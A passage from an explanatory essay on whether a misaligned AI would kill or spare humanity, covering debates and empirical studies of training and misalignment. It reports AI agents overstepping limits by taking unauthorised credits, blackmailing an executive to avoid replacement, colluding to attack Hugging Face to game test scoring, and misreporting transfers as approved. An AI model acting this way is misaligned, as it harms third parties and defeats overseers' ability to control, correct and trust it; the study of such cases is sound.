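His figures would change greatly if the AI were impatient. If it values everything 10 per cent less for each month it has to wait, it loses a tenth of the total value by waiting a month, instead of a sixty-billionth. It would then have to care about people far more than slightly to keep Earth livable.

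On the first two routes, an AI could kill people even if it cared about them somewhat, because it would be fighting for survival or control. These dangers are greatest before any AI is secure, when the figure of a billionth or a trillionth doesn't apply. Soares expected fights over resources to be short, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

### Caring about the wrong thing

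In the same discussion, Soares said it was moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something roughly like humans, but he expected it to want an improved version. Similarly, people who set out to preserve nature might also want to end the suffering of wild animals, which would make nature very different from what it is now. If an AI replaced us with beings it liked better, Soares would count that as killing us.

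In their second exchange, he granted that an AI willing to spend a trillionth of its resources on people's preferences "in precisely the right way" would give them a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubted that it would spend them that way. For example, it might grant everyone's wishes, and only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves with theirs.

Christiano replied that ordinary kindness doesn't require a complete theory of what other creatures want. Someone who tries to help them and finds that they hate it will try something else, and can tell without such a theory that they don't want to be murdered. Soares moved slightly towards Christiano's position, saying there was at least a one in a thousand chance that an AI would keep people and warp them instead of killing them. He was also unsure whether he was more than 90 per cent confident in his own view.

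Christiano has the stronger argument about whether people would live, since almost any attempt to respect our preferences would start with our wish not to die. Soares has a stronger case about what our lives would be like, because an AI could keep us alive but take away our freedom or change us beyond recognition.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page in the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that an AI picks up millions or billions of preferences, including one for "free people getting what they want", and spends a billionth of the universe's resources on satisfying that one. They still doubt that people would like the result.

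Even if an AI cared somewhat about people, its other preferences could interfere. People who like wildlife would still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that liked people would probably want to change some things about them. "Free people getting what they want" also has many possible meanings. An AI could keep people under the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions, and expect that an AI wouldn't care about us even this much.

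The list shows that the phrase is easy to misread, but not how likely a superintelligence is to misread it. Today's language models already recognize that "free people" doesn't include nematodes. For the argument to work, an AI's *preferences* would have to attach to the wrong meaning even though the AI understood the right one. Whether that would happen depends on how training shapes preferences, so a list of bad outcomes can't establish it.

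The reasons people are kind may also be missing for AIs. One reason, according to *Niceness is unnatural*, is that humans can often detect cheats and people who only pretend to care. Such people do less well, so humans benefit from really caring about others in a way they can verify. Developers try to reward AIs for caring, but if they can't tell real concern from a good imitation, they will reward both.

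Competition might also gradually eliminate an AI's slight care for people, as in Bostrom's case of AIs that develop under evolutionary pressure. A patient AI could avoid this by growing as fast as its rivals and using resources to help people only once its position was secure, but people would have to survive until then.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brought these arguments to a wider audience. Transformer's *Book Review* complained that Yudkowsky and Soares have no compelling explanation of why humans keep monkeys around, even though getting rid of them might serve our aims better. Soares's remark about horses is a partial answer, since some people like monkeys. But accepting that answer means accepting Christiano's point that one powerful species does spare weaker ones because it cares about them a little. The example of monkeys doesn't show whether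 AIs will resemble us in this respect.

In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they didn't mean the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to claim complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save him. They still consider it overwhelmingly more likely that AI would kill everyone.

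Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, takes a position closer to Christiano's in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He agrees that industrial expansion would kill people by default, perhaps by boiling the oceans. The outcome depends on whether the AIs care enough about keeping people alive to give up what that requires. He also considers AIs that actively want to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them. Training could produce such wishes because people feature so heavily in it. He thinks this is unlikely to be a large factor, though not a negligible one.

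In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin disagreed with Greenblatt and predicted either fairly few deaths or extinction. He expected people to fight back, so he thought it unlikely that industry would kill them incidentally while they stood by. He thought this could happen only if people lost all their power almost at once. He gave a 29 per cent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, a 63 per cent chance that a superintelligence would kill less than 1 per cent of people, and an 8 per cent chance of anything in between. These figures include futures in which AI never takes over. If it does take over, he expected about 89 per cent of people to die.

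None of these forecasts is based on measuring how much any AI cares about people, and small changes in a forecaster's views change them a lot. One commenter on Soares's essay first estimated a 50 per cent chance that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and later lowered the estimate to about 20 per cent.

### Telling slight care from none

An AI that gives people a trillionth of its concern would behave the same in nearly every test as one that gives them none, because such a small preference hardly ever changes a decision. If harming someone saves even 1 per cent of their effort, both AIs will do it.

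A system that cares slightly about others and one that is indifferent to them would behave differently when harm gains them nothing. Suppose researchers repeatedly offer a system two plans that serve its task equally well, one of which destroys the work of a weaker third party. A system that cares slightly will always avoid the destructive plan. An indifferent system that breaks ties at random will choose it about half the time, and has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of avoiding it ten times in a row. Researchers could then make the harmless plan gradually worse for the task to see how much the system will give up to avoid harm.

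A further test could show whether the system cares about the right thing by having the third party object to the help it is getting. A system that cares in Christiano's sense would change its plan, while one that preferred its own improved version of the third party would carry on.

Researchers could also check whether the preference survives more training. Christiano accepts that if developers train an AI for long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious liability, it will eventually stop being kind. If the preference disappeared after brief training of this kind, we would have little reason to expect it to last through a war between AIs.

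A system whose goal was only to appear kind would pass all these tests if it detected that researchers were watching. The researchers would need to hide the tests from it or find the preference directly in its internal workings. A more capable system would be harder to fool.

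## Whether training produces goals that leave people out

In the classic examples, someone writes the AI's goal by hand, and the goal mentions only paperclips or chess. A language model's goals, if it has any, instead come from training, in which developers choose what text the model learns from and what behaviour to reward. Whether those goals leave people out therefore depends on how training shapes them.

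### Three stages of training

In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing. Strictly speaking, this objective leaves people out, because it scores only the accuracy of the predictions. But to predict what a nurse will write about a patient, the model has to learn a lot about what people care about. It also learns to predict what swindlers will write, so pretraining gives it knowledge of human values without determining which of them it will act on.

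Developers then train the model to be a helpful assistant. They give it examples of good answers, ask people which of two answers they prefer, and adjust the model towards the preferred ones. They also train it on written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, both of which include avoiding harm to other people as well as the user. With this training, developers are trying to put people's welfare into the objective, but they can reward only what somebody notices. A rater comparing two factory plans may not see that one would poison a river.

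The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. A program that passes its tests earns the same score even if someone is hurt in the process. A goal that leaves people out could enter most easily at this stage, because the score leaves them out and because training now strengthens whole courses of action, whether or not a person would have taken them.

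### Rewarding the wrong thing

*Reward misspecification* occurs when designers reward something other than what they want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, recount a case that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described in 2016. A program learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, got points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a small lagoon and hit the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

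Training on human preferences can go wrong in a similar way, because the answers people approve of aren't always good for them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite research from 2022 in which models trained on human feedback changed their answers to match the user's likely views.

### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

An AI can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is exactly right. In *goal misgeneralisation*, it learns a goal that earns high rewards in training but proves wrong when circumstances change. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first explicit examples in systems that combine reinforcement learning with neural networks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an AI can be trained on a flawed reward and misgeneralise its goal at the same time.

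Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent in a simple grid world and rewarded it for chopping trees. Trees grew back faster when more were standing, and regrowth almost stopped once they were all gone, so the best strategy was to chop fewer when trees were scarce. The agent learned continuously in this one world, with no separate test and no way to start again.

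At first the agent acted at random and rarely cut anything, so there were usually about ten trees. At this stage, getting better at chopping always increased its reward, so its experience fitted "chop as fast as possible" just as well as "chop sustainably". When it became skilled enough, it cut down every tree in most copies of the world, and then received almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained, and the forest recovered. In other runs, Shah and colleagues stopped trees from growing back once none were left. The agent still cut down the last tree and could never recover.

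The reward in this experiment contained no mistake, since the agent would have earned more from a lasting forest. The agent ruined its world because, as it grew more skilled, it created a situation that its experience didn't cover. Something similar could happen to an AI whose concern for people had worked well only while it was weak. But the agent knew nothing about forests except what its rewards had taught it, while a language model has read that trees take years to grow. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how often a knowledgeable system would fail like this.

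Goal misgeneralisation could also turn an instrumental goal into a final one. Another agent learned to open chests with keys in a world where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a world with many keys and few chests, it collected keys it had no use for. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find this disturbing because power and resources are useful for almost any goal. If training rewards an AI often enough for acquiring them, the AI may come to pursue them for their own sake, and would then have no reason to stop when its tasks no longer required them.

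### A tangle of drives

Yudkowsky and Soares called one chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "You Don't Get What You Train For". Soares explained the idea in an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) by comparing training to human evolution. Our ancestors' liking for sweet and fatty food led them to eat healthily, but the same liking makes people ill now that they can manufacture biscuits and crisps. Natural selection favoured whoever left the most descendants, yet humans invented birth control. Soares expects training to give AIs shallow drives towards things that merely correlated with reward. A much smarter AI could then satisfy those drives in ways that have nothing to do with our welfare.

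Soares doesn't find it reassuring that today's chatbots are mostly helpful. A model that cares about helping people would give helpful answers in training, but so would a model with strange drives that happen to produce helpful answers there. We therefore can't infer from good behaviour in training which kind of model we have. Soares looks instead at cases where chatbots go wrong, such as encouraging a user's delusions, and thinks these are evidence of strange drives.

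In a talk in December 2025, Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, objected to learning only from the failures. He argued that people who became more worried when Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely should become less worried when later assistants don't. This is a good reply to Soares as long as the later assistants meet situations their training didn't cover. Users bring them such situations all the time, so their mostly decent behaviour is some reason to worry less, but it is much weaker evidence of how an AI would behave if it could overpower everyone.

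Carlsmith also pointed out a difference between training and natural selection. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't make them want it directly. A language model has a concept of human welfare from pretraining, before developers begin to reward it for being helpful, so they might succeed in making it care about human welfare itself. But they might also reinforce a related goal instead. As Soares says, a user might give a thumbs-up because the model helped them or because it flattered them, and flattery may be easier to learn.

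An AI that wanted people's approval wouldn't be indifferent to people in the way that a paperclip maximiser is, because its success would depend on them. But a powerful AI might find a way of getting approval that left people much worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore applies even if training produces drives that involve people, as long as the AI could satisfy those drives best without people living well.

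A review in Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven, partly because Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle how hard it is to give an AI the right goals. That seems fair. The analogy with food shows that a powerful selection process can produce drives that later stop serving what it selected for, but not how likely this is when people choose the rewards and can correct them.

### What language models understand

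Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that a new kind of AI avoids most of these problems. A *language agent* is a program that stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences and uses a language model to choose what to do next. If you want it to win a boat race, you can write "Try to win the race" without giving it points for targets. The model can distinguish winning from circling in a lagoon, and recognize that spare keys are no use when there are no more chests to open. Since the goals and plans are in plain language, people can read them and stop the program if a plan is dangerous.

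They illustrated the possible benefit with numbers. Carlsmith had earlier made estimates that implied about a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if people develop AI with general human-level abilities:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10.

The four factors are the chances that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones, that some systems then seek power, that they disempower humanity, and that this is a catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought language agents should lower the first three. Dividing the first and third by ten and halving the second leaves a risk of about 0.05 per cent, while smaller reductions leave about 1.9 per cent.

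Thorstad applies the same idea to Russell's story of the AI that gives everyone tumours to cure cancer quickly. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering without creating needless harm, which were limits that his badly specified goal had left out.

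Thorstad also expects misgeneralisation to become rarer as AIs train in a wider range of situations. Some of Shah and colleagues' results support him. One of their agents had to collect apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. After training in episodes of only 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always around, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. With episodes of 100 steps, it learned to switch to apples. But varied training doesn't always prevent misgeneralisation. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an agent that was meant to find cheese in a maze and instead learned to go to the upper right corner, where the cheese usually was. This happened even when researchers sometimes put the cheese elsewhere during training.

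### Knowing what is right and doing it

GPT-4o's answer about the tumours is good evidence that it understood the problem, but weaker evidence of what it would do. Thorstad described the harmful plan and asked GPT-4o to judge it. An AI doing the research would have to notice the harm by itself while putting most of its effort into finding a cure.

Soares gives an example in which chatbots can identify the right response but don't act on it. If you ask a chatbot whether to tell someone with symptoms of psychosis to get some sleep or that they are the chosen one, it recommends sleep. But in long conversations with people who had such symptoms, chatbots have encouraged their delusions, even though developers had told the chatbots not to.

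Shah and colleagues found a harmless case in which an older language model, Gopher, followed the pattern in its examples instead of a plain instruction. They gave it ten example dialogues in which the computer asked for the values of two unknown letters and then worked out a sum. The instruction was to give the answer once all the values were known. For 6 + 2, which has no unknown letters, Gopher produced the question "What's 6?" before answering 8. Newer models are far less likely to make this particular mistake, but training on rewards could create a similar conflict between what a model has read and what it has learned to do.

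Researchers can separate understanding from motivation by giving a model the same case in two forms. In one, they ask whether a plan is acceptable, and in the other, they assign a task for which that plan would be useful, without mentioning ethics. If the model condemns the plan in the first form but adopts it in the second, more moral knowledge won't help. The comparison is imperfect, since the model may have failed to notice that the two cases were the same.

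Thorstad's argument holds only in a narrower form. Russell's story depends partly on a machine that takes an instruction absurdly literally, and language models have made that much less plausible. But Yudkowsky and Soares worry mainly about an AI that understands what we want but has different goals.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also considered this possibility, imagining a future model, "GPT-10", that secretly had goals of its own. They thought it would have little opportunity to pursue them inside a language agent, because nobody would tell it that its answers were controlling an agent, and anything it wrote down for later could be inspected. The first reason is weaker now that developers train models specifically to act as agents. Inspection still helps if people or other programs read the notes and the model can't disguise their meaning.

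### What training on tasks does to earlier values

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also conceded that companies would have an incentive to invest in systems trained by reinforcement learning if those systems outperformed language agents. Developers have since combined the two approaches by training language models with much more reinforcement learning.

AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), an essay Peter Salib co-wrote, argues that training on problems with checkable answers could undo some of the benefits of imitation. Language models learned to reason mostly by imitating people, and they don't behave like maximisers. It is hard to picture one consuming the world to recount its paperclips. But training on checkable problems resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games and found strategies no human had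 taught it. If a model's human-like goals came from imitation, they may drift when training begins to reward results.

How far they drift should depend on whether harming people pays. Developers often penalise a model during reinforcement learning for departing from its earlier behaviour. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times a standard measure of that departure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the earlier model chose a plan with probability p₀, and the plan earns reward r, then ideal training ends with a probability proportional to

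p₀ × e^(r/β).

Say the earlier model chose a considerate plan 99 per cent of the time and a careless one the other 1 per cent. If both plans earn the same reward, these proportions stay the same, even though the reward doesn't depend on how the plans affect people. But if the careless plan earns 0.1 more, the result depends heavily on β.

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Careless plans if both earn the same | Careless plans if they earn 0.1 more |
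|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | about 3% |
| 0.02 | 1% | about 60% |
| 0.01 | 1% | more than 99% |

So a reward that leaves people out may not erase a model's concern for them, but training can erode that concern once careless plans earn more reward. Developers could prevent this by subtracting more than 0.1 for each careless plan, provided they could recognise one. The calculation also assumes that nothing else the model learns affects this choice. But a model may carry habits from one kind of task to another, so training it to cheat on programming tests might make it less considerate elsewhere, and training it to be honest might make it more considerate.

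The AI Frontiers essay bases its argument on how the training works and doesn't measure drift. To measure it, researchers would need to test the same model after different amounts of reinforcement learning, since a small change over a few weeks might become a large one if developers continued much longer.

### Whether an intelligent enough AI would reconsider

Even if training produced a goal that left people out, an AI might reconsider it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for danger relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". To escape human control, an AI would need greater general intelligence of the kind people have, but the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. People can reflect on their ends and change them, so a machine that was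 better than us at everything should be able to do this too.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI say it could work out that it might win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon argue that a program that considers only the board isn't dangerous, and that one able to reason about bribes and off switches should also be able to work out that some things matter more than winning at Go.

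In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the program could consider this thought and reject it, because being intelligent includes being hard to convince of false things. If "matters more" means "leads to more wins", nothing matters more than winning. If it means something that doesn't depend on the program's goal, such as causing less suffering, the program could agree that killing everyone would be worse and still have no reason to care.

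Häggström thinks reflection would save us only if three contested claims were all true: there is an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and anyone who knows it must act on it. He is sceptical but doesn't rule them out. Even if all three were true, people might not be safe. If the true morality were to create as much pleasure as possible, an AI that followed it might replace us with something that turned matter into pleasure more efficiently. Müller and Cannon anticipate the idea that an AI could have moral insight but no moral motivation. They say that anyone who relies on this idea needs to defend it, and that it would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary.

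Häggström's argument is stronger for a machine with a single fixed goal. But he admits that his reply assumes such a stable goal is possible, which is part of what is in dispute. A trained model might be more like a person, with several drives and no clear ranking among them. Müller and Cannon note that people often reflect on their goals when two of them conflict. Such a model could use some of its drives to criticise the others, so its goals might well change. A model that cared strongly about people might discard its liking for flattery, while one that cared only weakly about them might discard that concern as an obstacle to everything else it wanted.

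### How human-like the motives need to be

Carlsmith finds it plausible that training produces a tangle of strange drives, because AIs work very differently from human brains and some of the reasoning they write out during training is bizarre. But he disputes that strange drives are enough to doom us. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the essay his talk is based on, he accepts that the worry is serious for AIs that pursue long-term results as hard as they can, but he thinks we don't need to build AIs like that.

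In the talk, he compared AIs to programs that classify images. Altering a picture of a gorilla can make such a program label it a school bus, though any person would still see a gorilla. The program clearly doesn't process images as we do, but this doesn't mean it will fail on the pictures that matter. Similarly, an AI with alien motives will behave oddly in some unfamiliar situations. The argument works only if these include situations where the AI could seize power, and if the odd behaviour is seizing it.

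Carlsmith argues that Yudkowsky and Soares hold AIs to a standard that makes sense only for a ruler of the universe, whose values would have to be exactly right because nobody could correct them. He wouldn't trust a human in that position either. Salib similarly warns that human-like AIs could still be dangerous, since people fight one another over scarce resources. Carlsmith thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely and let people correct them or shut them down. Such an AI could still refuse to take part in something monstrous, like a conscientious objector, as long as it didn't resist retraining. He knows of no good argument that small flaws in an AI's motives would destroy this willingness to accept correction.

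He acknowledges that such an AI is hard to build if it also works tenaciously towards a distant result, because instrumental convergence gives it reasons to resist shutdown or seize resources, and something in its motives has to stop it. Customers may want tenacious AIs anyway, because a model that can run a research project for months has to keep going through many setbacks. As developers make it better at getting around obstacles, it becomes more important that it doesn't treat people as obstacles.

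## What present systems do when a task rewards taking more

Since 2025, researchers have put language models in situations where they could do better at a task by taking something that wasn't theirs. In July 2026, agents that were supposed to be taking tests acted against real organisations and people. Such cases are relevant to the argument about resources if the assigned task was harmless and the AI took what belonged to others in order to do it. It also matters whether the AI stopped taking things once the task was done, because taking that continues afterwards is a bigger problem than taking that ends with the task.

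### Another team's credits

The best test of this on recent models is in *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), which gives an AI agent ordinary office work on a simulated computer system. Each of the seven tasks has an official way to finish and a shortcut not mentioned in the prompt. Two of the tasks involve resources. In one, the agent has to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall, and it can move credits from another team without the finance department's required approval. In the other, it has to submit a job to a cluster of AI chips before a deadline, and it can use an account it wasn't assigned, which has a larger quota. The remaining tasks offer other shortcuts, such as overriding a maintenance control.

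Ten models did each of seven tasks three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it in 168 runs each. Three tasks, including the budget task, produced 73 of the cases, and the other four, including the task with the chips, produced the remaining 13.

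The conditions differed in their rules and in whether the official route worked. The table gives the results for six of them, calculated partly from the percentage-point differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Condition | Shortcuts taken in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with the task described as critical | 4 |
| Rules about the shortcut vague | 14 |
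| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

When the shortcut was permitted, agents took it 17 times if it helped with the task and only once if it didn't. Instrumental convergence would lead us to expect this difference, which counts against the idea that the models move credits whether or not it helps. Telling the agents that the task was critical had no effect, but blocking the official route raised the number of times they took the shortcut from 4 to 37.

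The overall figure of 5.1 per cent combines very different situations, including 18 runs in which the rules allowed the shortcut, so taking it was not a violation. When the rules forbade the shortcut and the official route was open, agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or 2 per cent.

In one run of the budget task, the official route was blocked, and the model GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short after making the savings it was allowed to make. It moved 500 credits from another team and reported that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 took another team's credits for a harmless task, but only as many as it needed. A machine of the kind Bostrom describes, which can never be certain enough of success, might have taken a few thousand more in case the shortfall grew.

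Ignorance of the rules explains few of these cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear evidence in 83 of the 86 runs that the agent used the shortcut to complete its task. Of those 83 runs, the agent tried the official route first in 74, and in 69 it opened the policy or another document stating the limit before crossing it. Some agents also misreported what they had done. One described an unauthorised transfer as approved by finance.

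In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. The samples were small, and the setting had no live users or lasting consequences. Agents wrote that they might be in a test in only 11 of the 1,680 runs, though a model can suspect this without writing it down.

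### Simulated agents short of energy

In most of the experiments in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), the agents had no assigned task. They lived on a grid of 30 by 30 squares, where every step used energy and an agent that ran out died. They could collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. In the harshest trials, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each, and there was no other energy on the grid.

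GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of these trials, and two Gemini 2.5 models attacked in half of them. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. Masumori and Ikegami then added a sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent.

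Masumori and Ikegami don't state how many trials they ran, but every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, and the averages fit six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap that wide would still turn up by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

They suggest that the drop is a sign of a genuine survival instinct, because GPT-4o held back when it was only a game. It is at least as plausible that the model was fitting its behaviour to the kind of story the prompt suggested. The standard prompt told agents that they could "attack and kill other agents" for energy, which hinted that attacks would matter. Milder wording gave similar results in preliminary trials, but it still offered attack as an option.

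They also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but in their own results GPT-4.1, which they count among the larger models, never attacked.

Longer simulations with plenty of energy give some idea of whether agents stop taking more. GPT-4.1-mini agents settled in the richest areas once they had enough, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. In another simulation, using only GPT-4o mini, most agents reproduced as soon as they had roughly the 150 units needed to do so, and a minority saved up much more first. Nobody had told the agents what the energy was for, so it is hard to say whether they took more than they needed.

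### Models that overshoot a target

Telling a model how much is enough gives a cleaner test of whether it stops. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) did this with two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one simulation, the model had to keep a quantity close to a target while random events pushed it up and down. The model saw its results after each of 100 steps, and each simulation ran ten times per model.

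Both models did well with a single target. With two independent targets, they often controlled one quantity but let the other keep growing. In one trial, GPT-4o mini handled both correctly for 41 steps, then began adding to one of them when it should have waited, and finished 227 units above a target of 100. In another trial, it added slightly larger amounts nearly every time, until it was adding more than 300 units in a step, and finished almost 11,000 units too high.

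A model maximising its score would have stopped adding units long before the end of that runaway trial, although the behaviour looks like a paperclip maximiser's and Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare it to one. A model gained 1 point for each unit it added and, once it was outside a small margin, lost 10 points for each unit above the target. On the second-last step, GPT-4o mini gained 325 points and lost nearly 110,000.

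One explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider is that a model continues the pattern in its own recent answers. That fits this trial well, because a series like 310, 315, 320, 325 looks more like counting than planning. They also consider that models fall back on maximising when they are unsure, or that long repetition disturbs their internal workings. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

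In another simulation, the model divided ten units per step between two stocks, with logarithmic rewards that favoured an even split. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to one stock from the eleventh step onwards. It earned about 254 points from the stocks over the whole trial, compared with about 337 if it had balanced them, and also incurred heavy penalties for the imbalance. A hint about balance in the prompt reduced such failures but did not eliminate them.

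Nobody owned the resources in these simulations, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no overall failure rates. The models are also old, so the results may not hold for newer ones. The experiments do suggest that an AI could overuse a resource without having any goal that calls for it, and if that AI managed a town's reservoir, the town could still run out of water.

### One model at sixteen points in its training

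The AI Frontiers essay predicted that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks might wear away the human-like goals that models learn by imitation, but didn't measure this. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training. The test used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 prompts on topics such as evading shutdown, hacking and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another language model judged whether each answer contained reasoning of that kind.

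| Stage of training | Share of answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25% |
| After training on preferences | 38% |
| After 200 steps of reinforcement learning | 46% |
| After 800 steps | 22% |
| Final model | 12% |

The tendency rose early, then fell to less than half its starting level. In a larger version of the model, tested only at the start and the end, it fell from 36 to 22 per cent. These results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning steadily makes models more inclined to such reasoning.

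The measurements are rough, however. A second judging model agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of answers at the peak, little better than chance, though it agreed on 88 per cent for the final model. Alparslan and colleagues also cut answers off at a fixed length. If the model had learned to reason at greater length over time, some of its later answers might have been cut off before it reached a decision, leaving less for the judge to flag.

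The prompts test what a model writes, which may differ from what it would do with real tools, and none of their six categories is specifically about acquiring resources. Still, the argument about drift needs this kind of measurement, and the one result so far doesn't support its simplest version.

### Blackmail for an ordinary goal

Bostrom's second reason for the paperclip maximiser to get rid of people was that they might switch it off. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested a similar situation in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). It had 16 models oversee email at an invented company, with a harmless goal such as serving American interests. Each model then read that an executive was about to replace it with a system that had the opposite goal, and that the executive was having an affair.

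In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail him 96 times, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80 times, and GPT-4o 15 times. Llama 4 Maverick never did until the researchers changed the prompt slightly. No model misbehaved when it faced neither a threat nor a conflict over its goal.

The researchers had deliberately removed the models' other options. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that nobody senior was reachable, and that his likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic says the models preferred ethical means when these were available. The scenario also resembles a thriller, with a secret, a villain and a five o'clock deadline, so a model trained on a lot of fiction might simply have been continuing the story.

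Another Anthropic experiment suggests that role-play may not fully explain the misbehaviour. The researchers told Claude to judge, before acting, whether it was in a test, and it misbehaved more often when it stated that the situation was real. This is only a correlation, and a model's statements about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

Anthropic also gave the models a chance to let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Fortune (2025) reported that most of them were willing to take actions that led to his death when they faced both replacement and a conflict over their goal. Anthropic called the set-up "extremely contrived". This is the only experiment here in which a simulated human life was at stake. The executive was in the models' way, but they had no use for anything he owned, so the result is relevant to whether AI systems would harm people who are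 obstacles to them, but is little evidence about whether they would take the resources people need to live.

When Anthropic published these results, it knew of no such case outside simulations. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 later took no shortcuts in the office tasks, but those tasks are too different from the earlier tests for us to conclude that newer models have improved.

### The attack on Hugging Face

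In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents on cybersecurity exercises when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Redwood Research attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also names an internal model that OpenAI calls highly persistent.

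According to the first account, summarised by The Decoder, the agents broke in to steal the solutions to the exercises. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could get it to pass them. Either way, they attacked another company to do well in a test.

The assigned task was harmless in its setting, since the agents were supposed to attack only software that the exercise provided. But it was less innocent than making paperclips, because its purpose was to find ways into computers. The exercise rewards agents for treating barriers as puzzles, and an agent solving mathematics problems might not have thought of breaking in anywhere.

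A fault in the exercises also played a part. Some were unintentionally impossible, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these. This explains why they looked for another way to pass, but not why they were willing to use one that harmed somebody else. METR found agents joining the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task.

Within hours, the agents had worked out answers that, as METR understands it, would have been accepted. They didn't submit them because they believed the scoring would also check how they had got the answers, a check OpenAI hadn't included. They kept working instead, and the work spread to another company's systems. This resembles the endless recounting of Bostrom's paperclip machine, but the agents' only doubt was about how they would be scored, and OpenAI might have settled it with a single sentence.

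Nobody knows whether the agents would have stopped once they had passed. Activity fell off after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish. Some agents had risked failing their own exercise to gain information for the group, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each was maximising its own score.

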